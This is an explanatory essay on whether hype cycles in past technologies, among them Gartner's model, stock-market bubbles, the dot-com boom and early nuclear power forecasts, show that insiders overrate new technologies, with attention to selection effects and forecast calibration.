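# Hype cycles in past technologies as evidence on insider overconfidence

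## What is a hype cycle, and what would count as insider overconfidence?

Software agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user with some independence. In 1996 the computer scientist Hyacinth Nwana wrote that any information-based organisation that ignored them "may be committing commercial hara-kiri". By 1999 he and a colleague, Ndumu, had concluded that expectations for agents were too high. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) suggests that the companies that invested in agents in the 1990s were perhaps the ones that harmed themselves.

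Nuclear power, cold fusion, nanotechnology, cryptocurrency and the earlier waves of artificial intelligence all produced famous promises that we can check, but these are a poor sample for judging whether people close to a new technology usually overrate it. People picked these promises because they were famous, and failures may be easier to remember. This is a selection effect, a distortion that comes from who enters a group or which cases people remember. Writers on the subject also tend to confuse public excitement, share prices and the beliefs of the people doing the work, a mistake that the best-known model in the field makes easy.

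### Gartner's model

A hype cycle is a pattern in which expectations of a technology rise to a peak, collapse, and then recover to a plateau of ordinary use. The name comes from Gartner, a technology research and consulting firm. In 1995 its analyst Jackie Fenn noticed that interest in new technologies tended to rise, fall and return a year or two later, according to *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, an Irish Times interview with her colleague Mark Raskino. Gartner turned the observation into a regular product. Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2018) report in *Opinion formation dynamics* that it produced around a hundred charts a year, covering some 1,900 technologies.

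The curve has five phases. The first, the innovation trigger, is a breakthrough, a demonstration or just a press release that gets people talking, usually when only laboratory prototypes exist. Press coverage and a few early successes then raise hopes to the peak of inflated expectations, when products are still expensive and awkward. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, give the example of Bluetooth headsets, which cost $200 in 2002 although the chip inside would probably end up costing about $5. In the trough of disillusionment that follows, trials fail in public, the press loses interest and suppliers merge or close. On the slope of enlightenment, second- and third-generation products appear and firms learn what the technology is good for. The plateau of productivity begins when roughly 30 per cent of the intended users have adopted the technology.

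Gartner's explanations differ on how long the cycle takes. Linden and Fenn allow five to eight years for a normal technology, two to four for a fast one and one or two decades for a slow one. Raskino told The Irish Times ten to thirty years. The page for Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) gives "between three and five". Because these estimates vary so much, it is hard to say when a technology has failed to follow the curve.

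The definitions of the chart's axes have also varied. In 2003 Gartner labelled the vertical axis "visibility" and the horizontal one "maturity". Visibility had no standard unit, though ITWeb's *Gartner tweaks Hype Cycle* (2009) lists press coverage, marketing buzz and press conferences as examples of what went into it. In 2009 the firm renamed the vertical axis "expectations", which Raskino defines as people's belief in the future value of the innovation. The horizontal axis is time in some accounts, while Gartner's current wording relates expectations to an innovation's proven value over time. Linden and Fenn explain that analysts place each technology by consensus, relying mostly on the amount of hype early on and giving more weight to maturity later. Raskino lists stock-market activity, media citations and clients' enquiries among the inputs, and Gartner now also mentions surveys and conversations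 with suppliers and clients. The vertical axis is therefore now named for belief rather than publicity, but many of the chart's inputs are still signs of attention. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, similarly object that the model switches between expectation and visibility, and they doubt that one curve can represent every group with a stake in the technology.

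The shape itself comes from adding two simpler curves. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, following an earlier paper by Steinert and Leifer, describe a bell-shaped curve of excitement, which spreads from person to person and then dies down, and an S-curve of technical maturity, where progress is slow, then fast, then levels off as the technology nears its limits. Write $B(t)$ for excitement at time $t$ and $M(t)$ for maturity. The hype curve is then

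$$E(t) = B(t) + M(t),$$

and it falls whenever excitement fades faster than maturity grows, that is, when $-B'(t) > M'(t)$. It follows that a trough is not inevitable even on the model's own terms. If a technology matures early enough, the growth in $M$ covers the decline in $B$. Linden and Fenn report something like this for text messaging and instant messaging, which people took up without much fanfare. If $M$ never rises there is only the bell, and the technology stays in the trough. That can't be rare, since Raskino says that only about 40 per cent of the innovations Gartner tracks reach the plateau.

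However, the sum adds an amount of attention or belief, $B$, to an amount of performance, $M$. Somebody has to choose how to convert one into the other, and the height of the peak relative to the plateau depends on that choice. The drop from peak to plateau therefore can't measure how far anyone overestimated the technology.

### Why a peak in publicity does not measure what insiders believe

Press coverage of a technology could triple in a year and then fall back to where it started, even if the people building it never changed their opinion of it. Linden and Fenn themselves attribute the first rise mainly to the media, which speculate about a technology's prospects before there is much to report.

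Hashemi and colleagues present a mathematical model in which collective expectation peaks and crashes even though nobody's standards of judgement change. Pieces of favourable information flow at a steady rate into a public pool, whose size represents collective expectation. Experts examine the oldest piece first. If it has waited less than a fixed time, they put it back as fresh enthusiasm; if it has waited longer, its drawbacks have come to light and they discard it. At first every wait is short, so nothing leaves and the pool grows. As the pool grows, waits get longer, until many pieces pass the time limit together and the pool drains quickly. The delay that produces the crash is an assumption, so the model shows what could happen and is not evidence about any real technology. Still, because a crash could happen this way, a surge and collapse in coverage does not by itself show that experts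 lost their judgement and then recovered it.

Insiders contribute to hype, and their reasons for doing so make it a worse guide to what they believe. *How media hype affects our physics teaching* (2023) defines hype as optimistic coverage meant to generate excitement, usually among non-experts, and notes that researchers often drive it themselves to attract funders. The incentive varies by technology. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015), which compares hybrid and fuel-cell cars, found that companies and others have a strong reason to raise expectations when an innovation needs new infrastructure. Few would build hydrogen filling stations, for example, if carmakers sounded doubtful about their own hydrogen cars. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012) describes the hydrogen boom as having set off a "rhetorical expectations race" alongside the race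 to innovate. A company's claims in such a race may be sincere, but it would probably make similar claims even if it had doubts.

A third phenomenon is the boom and bust episode, a sharp rise and fall in the prices of shares tied to a technology. It can happen even if investors aren't foolish. Hashemi and colleagues cite John Maynard Keynes's remark that speculators try to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". A trader who thinks a technology is worthless can still buy the shares if he expects others to want them later.

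### Insiders differ in what they know and what they stand to gain

An insider is someone who researches, builds, funds, regulates or sells a technology. Because this definition is broad, a claim about "what insiders thought" means little unless we know which insiders it covers.

Core researchers do the technical work themselves and know which problems remain unsolved, though they also depend on grants and have often staked their careers on the technology. Promoters (company executives, salespeople, some heads of laboratories) may know the work mainly through other people's reports, and they gain when others believe in it. Investors have money at risk, but they can profit before the technology has succeeded. Linden and Fenn observe that around the peak, venture capitalists may be interested in selling some of the start-ups they funded early. Regulators have no product to sell, but they may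 work for a government that has already committed itself to the technology.

These positions can overlap. A start-up's founder may also be its chief scientist, main salesman and largest shareholder, which makes it hard to tell in which capacity she made a forecast. The differences still matter. *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (Konrad, Markard and colleagues, 2012) traces how different kinds of organisation contributed to the excitement over stationary fuel cells and then responded differently to the disappointment. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough" holds that committed users and promoters have the least doubt about a technology, and that core researchers have more. If so, the most quotable insiders would be the least representative of insiders as a whole.

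### Being too early and being too sure

Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* separates three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to other people, and being too precise in one's beliefs. For forecasts about technology, the errors that matter most are optimistic bias and miscalibration. Optimistic bias means that forecasts are on average too early or too large. Miscalibration is a mismatch between how certain forecasters claim to be and how often they are right, regardless of the direction of their errors.

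A forecaster can be consistently too optimistic without being too sure of herself. Suppose she predicts arrival dates for ten inventions, each "give or take six years," and each invention arrives exactly five years after the date she gave. Her dates are biased toward optimism, but every one of her ranges contains the actual date. Anyone who knows her record can correct her predictions by adding five years.

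A second forecaster gives a range of dates for each of twenty inventions and says he is 90 per cent confident in each range. About eighteen of the ranges should contain the true date, but only ten do. Of the other ten inventions, five arrive before his range opens and five arrive after it closes, by similar margins, so his average error is close to zero. He needs wider ranges, because adding years to his dates would not help. This record is plausible. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people's 90 per cent ranges contain the truth as little as half the time.

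The errors can also occur together. If the first forecaster had said "give or take two years", she would have missed every time and been badly miscalibrated as well as biased.

Forecasters can be too sure of their accuracy without being much biased towards optimism. Researchers at Berkeley examined 16,559 economic forecasts from a long-running American survey of professionals. The forecasters were 53 per cent confident in their accuracy but correct only 23 per cent of the time, with little evidence of optimistic bias, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). Even when they were completely certain, they were right only two-thirds of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). How well forecasters judge their own uncertainty seems to depend on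 how far ahead they are looking. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that their stated uncertainty matched their errors for forecasts up to about a year ahead, but not beyond. Findings about economists may not apply to engineers, but promises about new technologies nearly always look more than a year ahead.

Insiders would count as overconfident if their forecasts were too early, too large or too certain across a set of cases that weren't chosen because they failed. To show that being an insider contributed to the error, we would also need informed outsiders who did better on the same questions, since everyone might overrate new technologies equally.

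### Feasibility, timing and scale

A promise about a technology has three parts: that it will work, when it will work, and how much difference it will make. Calling the promise "hype" doesn't specify which part was wrong.

Linden and Fenn describe "ghost" technologies, which basically work but lack the users or the business case to spread. Their examples in 2003 included interactive television and video on demand. A 1990s promise that viewers would soon be able to order films over a wire was therefore right about feasibility but wrong about timing. In 2003 it also looked wrong about scale, but streaming has since proved it right on that point. Raskino recalls early claims that RFID tags, small radio labels that identify an object, would have a huge variety of uses. The tags do work, but those claims overstated their scale, because the tags settled into narrower jobs such as tracking goods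 in warehouses and shops.

Feasibility is often the easiest of the three parts to score, because a device works or it doesn't, although working in a laboratory is different from working at a tolerable price. Timing can be scored only against a date, and many promoters avoid giving one. Until it arrives, a late technology also looks the same as one that never will. Technologies that never arrive have no arrival date, so averaging only the completed cases makes the forecasters look better than they were. Scale is the hardest to score, because a word like "revolutionise" fits almost any outcome short of total failure.

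### What each case must supply

To count as evidence, a historical case needs a dated claim, quoted or paraphrased closely enough to show how strong it was. It also needs the claimant's role, because a core researcher's estimate and a sales pitch are evidence of different things. It must record whether other insiders disagreed at the time. If half the field thought the claim absurd, the case is evidence of overconfidence in one person or faction, not in insiders generally. Finally, it needs the outcome, with feasibility, timing and scale assessed separately.

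Nwana's warning only partly meets this standard. It has a date, an author who knew the field, and an outcome of sorts in his own later retreat. But he hedged with "may be committing" and set no deadline, and the quotation alone doesn't show how many of his colleagues agreed. It illustrates inflated expectations well but would be almost impossible to score.

The more readily each generation of insiders declares its own era special, the less evidence the declaration alone provides. In December 2024, nearly three decades after Nwana, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella said that business applications would probably "all collapse" in the era of software agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one technology in twenty is a turning point, and that insiders announce a turning point for 95 per cent of those and for 80 per cent of the rest. Hearing the announcement then raises the probability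 of a turning point from 5 per cent to about 6. If insiders made the announcement for only 10 per cent of the rest, it would raise the probability to about a third. The announcement could still be true in either case. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen make a similar point about agents, noting that inflated expectations in the past prove nothing about the future and that neural networks went through several hype cycles before their breakthrough in the 2010s.

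## How often do new technologies go through boom, bust and recovery?

In 2003 Linden and Fenn described the hype cycle as the "typical progression" of an emerging technology, which is a claim about how often technologies follow it. If most technologies that crash later recover, a crash is no reason to give up on one. But a promoter who calls a crash a passing phase is probably wrong if most of them never recover.

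To check the claim, a researcher would want a list of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, a record of expectations for each one over time, and a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as a peak, a trough and a recovery. The list is the hardest part, and most researchers have instead started from Gartner's own charts or from technologies already well known for their hype.

### Checking Gartner's charts

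A single Gartner chart can't show whether technologies follow the hype cycle, because analysts have to place every technology they include somewhere on the curve. The chart has no place for a technology that climbed steadily or one that never generated excitement. Evidence has to come from how technologies move between one year's chart and the next, or from records that Gartner didn't make.

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined how Gartner had treated the 46 technologies in its energy and utilities reports from 2003 to 2009. They then looked more closely at three examples: tidal power, photovoltaic generation and integrated gasification combined cycle, in which a power station turns coal or another fuel into gas before burning it. For each, they counted news articles as a measure of visibility and search requests as a measure of users' interest.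 They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base its curve on an explicit mathematical model.

This is mainly a criticism of Gartner's procedure. It is weaker evidence about what happens to technologies, partly because seven years is a short time in the energy business. Linden and Fenn allow one or two decades for a slow technology, so the years 2003 to 2009 would cover between about a third and 70 per cent of the cycle. A technology that hadn't recovered by 2009 might still have been on schedule. Three examples are also too few to yield a rate. But it was fair to demand a model, since nobody can prove a placement wrong without knowing what data would have put the technology somewhere else.

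Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence that technologies pass through the successive stages. This was a lenient test because Gartner's analysts had the curve in mind when they placed technologies on it, so any bias in the data should have favoured the model. Dedehayir and Steinert still found "incongruences" in the firm's reports.

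They proposed looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within the older life-cycle models, which follow a technology from its introduction through growth to maturity. Shi and Herniman explain that a surge of patents or research spending might mark a peak of enthusiasm, and that a single technology might have several peaks, because early adopters read technical publications while later ones follow the mainstream press. Someone who counted articles in engineering journals could then find a peak years earlier than someone who counted newspaper stories, and both dates would be correct for the readers concerned.

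Shi and Herniman also observe that most academic work has tried to verify that hype cycles exist, measuring them by patents, press coverage or searches. One clear case is enough to show that they exist, but it doesn't show whether that case is typical.

A recent review suggests that research on the hype cycle has moved slowly. In *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published articles and found that academics and industry see the model differently. Badenhorst and colleagues credit the model with some benefits, but they think it oversimplifies and report flaws in its method and in how Gartner gathers information. They call for a mathematical version backed by evidence, which is very close to what Steinert and Leifer asked for fifteen years earlier.

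### Following technologies one at a time

Some researchers have studied particular technologies instead of Gartner's charts. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) examined three hypes: telephone calls over the internet, gene therapy (treating disease by changing a patient's genes) and high-temperature superconductivity (carrying electricity without resistance in materials that need less cooling than earlier superconductors). They found that the patterns "vary a lot" and that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels affect one another. For example, a failed medical trial might do limited damage if people have other reasons to believe in the therapy, but much more if the whole field's hopes rest on that trial.

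All three technologies were chosen because they had been hyped, so we can't use the comparison to estimate what share of technologies attract hype. It does count against Gartner's hype cycle, because a single curve did not describe what happened to all three.

A 2012 study produced a result much more favorable to the model. According to Shi and Herniman, Alkemade and Suurs collected several thousand "expectation events" from the emerging Dutch biofuels field between 2000 and 2008. These were public statements of some importance, such as a hopeful or doubtful remark about a technology, or a promise or target from someone with the power to change the rules. They found signs of a hype cycle in all three technologies they followed.

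Their measure reflects expectations better than a count of articles does, because an article about a failure adds as much to the count as an article about a success. But their measure still records only what people were willing to say in public.

Finding a hype cycle in three technologies out of three is also weaker evidence than it seems. If only 37 per cent of technologies went through a hype cycle, a researcher who picked three at random would still find that all three had done so about one time in twenty, because $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. These three came from the same country and the same nine years, so they were not a random sample, and their fortunes were probably connected. Shi and Herniman note that enthusiasm for an innovation can turn because a competing innovation changes people's expectations or because financial markets move. If one technology's peak helped to cause another's trough,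 the study is closer to one independent observation than to three.

### How many come back

In 2016, Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures who had earlier marketed products for Netscape and VMware, reviewed two decades of Gartner's annual chart of emerging technologies, the best known of its hype cycle charts, going back to the first. He had looked for an existing review and found nothing useful, as he recounts in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which first appeared on LinkedIn. According to his firm's summary, Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, Gartner's predictions did "not that well."

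Mullany's examples from the 1995 chart show how differently technologies can end up. Object-oriented programming, a way of building software out of self-contained units, became so common that people stopped remarking on it. Emergent computing dropped out of public consciousness. Speech recognition looked almost ready in 1995, and early optimists were right that it was feasible, but it took decades longer to mature.

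These examples also show that publicity can be a poor measure of a technology's success. Object-oriented programming faded from conversation because it had succeeded completely, while emergent computing faded because it had not. A graph of press mentions could look much the same for both.

The Economist extended Mullany's review in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the full cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If the technologies that complete the cycle are the same ones that recover from the trough, then out of 100 technologies, about 50 fall into the trough, of which 20 recover and 30 don't. The other 50 never have a trough, either because they spread without one or because they never get far enough to disappoint anyone.

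If these numbers are even roughly right, only a minority of technologies go through the full hype cycle, and recovery is the stage most often missing. But a technology that crashes may be no less likely to succeed than one that doesn't. Raskino puts the share of innovations tracked by Gartner that reach the plateau at about 40 per cent. If that rate applied to the same 100 technologies, 40 would reach the plateau, including 20 of the 50 that went through a trough and 20 of the 50 that didn't. The success rate would be the same in both groups, so a crash would not help predict whether a technology would succeed. The exact match is probably luck, since the two estimates come from different people who may have defined success differently, but the estimates don't support the idea that a trough is a stage on the way to success.

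The estimates are also limited because "never" can only mean "not by 2024". A similar count made in 2000 would probably have put speech recognition among the technologies that never recovered.

A more basic problem is that Gartner's charts include only technologies that its analysts noticed and expected to interest clients. The charts probably omit useful inventions that spread without hype, which makes hype look more common among successes than it is. They also omit inventions that failed before anybody heard of them, which makes the overall success rate look too high. A figure like Raskino's 40 per cent therefore applies to technologies that Gartner had already selected, and would be far too high for inventions in general.

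Gartner makes some allowance for failure. The technology writer David Gerard quotes a 2018 edition of its guide to the hype cycle that includes a category called "obsolete before plateau", for innovations that will fail in the market or lose out to competing solutions. He thinks this concedes too little, because it still avoids technologies that are almost entirely hype and have shown no practical use after ten years. He advises promoters, "Stop telling people that your failure just logically has to be followed by success." The Economist estimates that more technologies fail to recover from a crash than recover, which supports his point.

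### Share prices after major innovations

Share prices are easier to study than expectations because prices are numerical and exchanges have recorded them for a long time. But they measure something different, because a share's price depends on both the technology and how much of its value the company can keep.

Sorescu and colleagues (2018), in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, tested for bubbles in the shares of companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. They defined a bubble as any boom and bust episode and found one in 73 per cent of cases, or about 37 of the 51. Alina Sorescu says in INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), the publisher's announcement of the results, that earlier studies had relied on hindsight about price movements. Her team used statistical tests and tied each bubble to a specific innovation.

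The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, was more visible to the public at launch, and had the potential for indirect network effects. These effects arise when a product becomes more valuable because other firms make things to go with it, as app developers did for the smartphone. Companies typically issued new shares during the bubble, and they raised more money when the bubble was bigger. INFORMS also reports that this capital was associated with faster and stronger growth in awareness of the innovation, even after the bubble had burst. A company can therefore emerge from a bust with more money to develop its technology than it would have had without the bubble.

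The finding that sounds oddest is that investors in these companies did well over the bubble as a whole. Sorescu and colleagues measured buy-and-hold abnormal returns, which compare the gain from holding a share throughout a period with the gain from holding a benchmark such as the wider market. If $r_t$ is the share's return in period $t$ and $m_t$ is the benchmark's, then over $T$ periods the abnormal return is

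$$\text{BHAR} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+r_t) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+m_t).$$

An investor's return from a boom and bust depends on when they bought. If a share rises from £100 to £300 and then falls to £150, while the market rises by 10 per cent over the whole period, an investor who held it throughout makes 50 per cent. The abnormal return is $1.5 - 1.1 = 0.4$, or 40 percentage points. An investor who bought at the peak loses half their money.

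Sorescu and colleagues take the positive returns as a sign that the innovations added value to the firm and the economy despite the bubble. This is plausible, but their sample partly guarantees it. They chose innovations already known to be major, and it would be strange if the companies that introduced them had created no value.

The choice of sample also limits what we can infer from the 73 per cent figure. It is the chance of a bubble given an important innovation, but an investor or a minister watching a boom needs the chance of an important innovation given a bubble. To estimate that, we'd have to know how often share prices boom and crash around unimportant innovations. Suppose there were 500 of these alongside the 51 important ones, and 30 per cent of them had bubbles too. There would be 150 bubbles around unimportant innovations and 37 around important ones, so only about one bubble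 in five would involve an important innovation. If just 3 per cent of the unimportant innovations had bubbles, the figure would be about seven in ten. The study includes no unimportant innovations, so we can't use it to judge which figure is closer to the truth. It does show that a crash in the shares is compatible with a technology's turning out to be important, and is even normal for such technologies.

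### When there is no bubble

In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), the business-school academics Goldfarb and Kirsch argue that earlier research had a related flaw, because studying only bubbles can't show what causes them. They compare this to studying the diets of Triple Crown winners and discovering that they ate more oats than vegetables. That is no reason to feed a horse oats, since the horses that came last may have eaten them too. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore looked for technologies that might have set off a bubble but didn't.

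They began with 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, taken from the literature on "long waves", the theory that big inventions set off economic surges lasting decades. They used these cases to develop an explanation of when bubbles form, then tried it on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, for a total of 88. Nobody had compiled share prices for many of the early cases, and they had to reconstruct an index of telephone stocks from old Boston newspapers.

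Goldfarb and Kirsch's opening cases show that speculation in a technology is only loosely connected to its importance. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. They report that, even with dividends counted, the price did not regain its 1929 level until the 1960s, by which time the company earned most of its money from television. Insulin transformed the health of diabetic children, but they found no speculation in it.

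The telephone is harder to classify because Bell's share price partly followed the company's legal prospects rather than opinions of the telephone. In 1879 the company could get only $50 for shares with a face value of $100. It then settled its legal dispute with Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, and within months the last of the same batch of shares sold for $600. This twelvefold rise took less than a year, but at least some of it was reasonable because Bell's most dangerous competitor had just agreed to stay out of the telephone business. Bell shares later doubled from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, fell to $150 by the summer of 1884, and recovered after the Supreme Court upheld Bell's patent in 1887.

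Goldfarb and Kirsch name four things that make a bubble more likely. The first is uncertainty, especially about who will make money from the technology and how. In the early 1920s no one knew whether the profits in radio would come from broadcasting, selling sets or making transmitters, so investors could find a story to support buying any of them. The second is "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on the one technology and whose shares people can buy. The third is stories that lead investors to believe the same thing. Human flight made a better story than Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic, and after Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic 127 aviation-related companies floated on the stock market. The fourth is novice investors, who are more likely to buy when they can see that a technology is useful and don't realise how poorly usefulness predicts profits.

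Electric lighting in two cities best illustrates the argument. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve electric arc lamps. The press covered it widely, and a story spread that electric lighting was inevitable. But Cleveland had no bubble, because the money for Brush's company came from a small circle of rich local businessmen, who mostly meant to keep their shares and would have had trouble selling them anyway.

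London had a boom and bust in electric lighting shares in 1882. A company founded there to exploit Brush lamps produced many offshoots, known as "little Brushes", and in the first five months of the year British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital. The London Stock Exchange would list any company whose shares people wanted to trade. It also settled accounts only once a fortnight, so people could buy shares they couldn't pay for and sell them before payment was due. In mid-May the leading company lost £600,000 of its value in three days.

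The lamps were the same in both places, so their quality can't explain the difference. The stock exchange is probably not the whole explanation, since Parliament had also granted lighting companies local monopolies, and Goldfarb and Kirsch warn against resting much on one example. Even so, the comparison is a strong warning against judging a technology's merits by its share prices. It also shows that a crash can itself do harm. After the bust, Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a law that slowed the spread of electric light, and much of London stayed dark into the 1890s while Paris and New York were lit.

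Goldfarb and Kirsch's scheme is partly circular, however. They call a boom and bust episode a bubble only if many novices were investing at the time and if they can identify the stories that accompanied it, but they also list novices and stories among the causes of bubbles. Some of the association is therefore true by definition. The problem is less serious for boom and bust episodes, which they define by price alone. The theory can fail for these episodes, and it sometimes does. They devote part of a chapter to technologies that should have produced bubbles according to their theory but never did.

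Goldfarb and Kirsch, like Sorescu and colleagues, sampled only innovations that scholars had already identified as major. Because Goldfarb and Kirsch included cases without bubbles, their study offers some evidence about what sets off speculation among important technologies. But neither sample shows how many booms formed around technologies that have since been forgotten.

### Railways and the dot-com boom

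People defending a technology after a crash usually cite the railways and the internet. Both are valid but limited examples. Relative to the British economy of the time, the Railway Mania of the 1840s was several times the size of the dot-com bubble, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch. Shareholders lost heavily when it ended, but the companies built much of the network they had planned, and railways remained Britain's main form of long-distance land transport until well into the twentieth century.

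The dot-com boom took off on 9 August 1995, when Netscape, which made a web browser, first sold shares to the public. The NASDAQ index, which is heavy with technology companies, closed that day at 1,005. It peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000 and fell 77 per cent to 1,185 by 23 September 2002, wiping out $4.4 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, the index did not return to its peak until January 2018. The internet had reorganised shopping, news and much of office work long before then, so using share prices to date the technology's recovery would put it years too late.

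The toy retailer eToys shows how an insider could be right about a technology but wrong about his own company. Its chief executive, Toby Lenk, believed that the internet was changing retail and would soon make traditional shops a thing of the past. He described online commerce as a land grab, in which a company should take territory first and worry about profits later. In February 2000 investors valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35 per cent more than the established chain Toys "R" Us, although eToys' sales for all of 1999 were about what Toys "R" Us could take in one day. eToys closed in March 2001. Lenk was right that people would buy toys online, but he expected traditional shops to disappear too soon and had no good grounds for thinking that his company would be the one to profit. Amazon, which was part of the same boom and told investors much the same story, survived.

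Analysts did no better at picking the winner. In February 2000 investors valued a Yahoo customer at three times as much as an Amazon customer because they expected online advertising to be less competitive than retail. Advertising turned out to be the better business, but Yahoo did not become its leader. Nobody in 2000 had the experience to predict this. Goldfarb and Kirsch estimate that fifty thousand would-be entrepreneurs founded dot-coms between 1998 and 2002, and none of them had built an internet business before.

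A boom also changes who the insiders are. In the early 1990s venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10 per cent of all venture investments. By 2000 newcomers made 40 per cent. Newcomers have the least experience of how booms end. If enthusiasts are more likely than sceptics to enter a booming field, average confidence among its insiders will rise even if no individual becomes more confident. Because of this selection effect, a survey of insiders at the height of a boom would partly measure who had just joined.

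People still cite the railways and the internet because both recovered. Airships never returned to regular long-distance passenger service after the *Hindenburg* disaster of 1937 halted interest in them. In that case the machine itself failed, whereas railway companies kept laying track while their shares fell, and the number of internet users kept growing throughout the crash of 2000 to 2002.

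## What did the builders of nuclear power expect, and what happened?

Airships vanished from passenger service, but nuclear reactors kept running after most of the hopes for them had failed. At the end of 2000 the world had 438 nuclear power plants, which supplied about 16 per cent of its electricity, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). People who had promised that reactors would work were right, but they were badly wrong about how many there would be and what they would cost.

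In 1904, decades before the atomic bomb, the physicist Ernest Rutherford suggested that anyone who could control the rate of radioactive decay would get enormous energy from a little matter, though by 1933 he was dismissing the idea. Enrico Fermi's team produced the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago in 1942. After the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, newspapers and politicians spoke of an "atomic age", which included weapons, power stations and medicine. Congress put weapons and civilian power under a single body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Studies from the late 1940s and early 1950s concluded that reactors would compete with coal and oil because nuclear fuel would cost almost nothing, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (1994).

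### "Too cheap to meter"

The most famous prediction of the period came from Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, who told a meeting of science writers in 1954 that their children could expect "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted that people would know famine only from history books, travel quickly and safely under the sea, and live far longer.

Defenders of the industry have since argued that Strauss meant fusion, which joins light atomic nuclei, not fission, which splits heavy ones and powers every commercial reactor. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, made the fullest case for this reading in 1980. Strauss championed the AEC's fusion programme but could not have named it in a speech because it was still secret.

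Strauss was almost certainly talking about fission when he predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, examined the argument that Strauss meant fusion and found no support for it in Strauss's papers. Strauss's staff had made suggestions for the speech, and these concerned the civilian reactor programme. A few days after the speech, radio reporters asked him about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he described fusion power as a very distant prospect and stressed the word "very".

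Strauss was speaking for himself, not the industry. He told the science writers that a serious government body shouldn't make predictions, but that he would make some as a private person. Electricity companies were annoyed. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the phrase "a myth", since fuel made up so little of a customer's bill, and the editors of the trade magazine Electrical World called it a "delusion". The critics had the stronger argument, because building the plant accounts for most of the cost of nuclear electricity. Even if uranium were free, customers would still face a large bill, and they would still have to pay for the wires.

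James Ramey, a former AEC commissioner, later said that nobody had taken Strauss very seriously. His recollection may be self-serving, but the utilities complained at the time. Strauss's phrase is therefore poor evidence of what insiders in general believed, although it is good evidence of what one senior promoter was willing to tell journalists.

### Rickover's paper reactors

A year before Strauss's speech, Hyman Rickover, the naval officer in charge of putting reactors into submarines, contrasted "academic" reactors with "practical" ones in *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo* (Rickover, 1953). He described academic reactors, which nobody was building, as small, simple, cheap and quick to build, mostly from existing parts, and practical reactors as large, complicated, expensive, behind schedule and in need of immense work on apparently trivial matters such as corrosion.

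In his example, a designer working on paper might assume that a fuel rod in 600 °F water would yield 10,000 megawatt-days of heat per ton of uranium. No such rod had yielded more than 4,000, and eight years of work had not produced a metal casing that performed really well even at 200 °F.

Rickover also explained why officials kept hearing optimistic claims. Designers who had never built a reactor had time to write reports and give talks, he wrote, and they spoke confidently because they didn't know what would go wrong. Engineers with a real reactor to finish "speak less and worry more". Rickover's own warning first appeared in a classified journal, while Strauss gave his prediction to a room full of reporters.

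Rickover supported nuclear power. According to Time's *The Man in Tempo 3*, he had long wanted the government to pay for civilian reactors as proving grounds. The AEC gave him and the manufacturer Westinghouse the job of building the first large one, which reached full power at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957. His fuel-rod example is now out of date. According to a note beside the online copy of his memo, fuel now yields more than 60,000 megawatt-days per ton in hot, pressurised water. Engineers solved the technical problem he had considered so hard, but the delays and expense he described persisted.

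### The forecasts for 2000

Strauss gave no date or quantity, so we can score his prediction only loosely. Official capacity forecasts are much easier to score. The unit is the gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of one large reactor.

In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have 40 GW of nuclear capacity in 1980. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* lists later forecasts for the same year: 95 GW in 1966, 145 GW in 1967, 151 GW in 1971 and 102 GW in 1974. The country had about 50 GW at the start of 1979, so the 1962 forecast was slightly too low and the 1971 forecast was about three times too high. Forecasts normally improve as the date approaches, but these got worse because utilities had started ordering reactors in large numbers, and forecasters took the orders as a guide to what would follow.

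In 1975, Goodman and Krymm wrote in the IAEA's bulletin that forecasts of nuclear capacity depended on "the optimism of the forecaster" and on when the forecast was made. Their own reference case was 3,600 GW worldwide in 2000.

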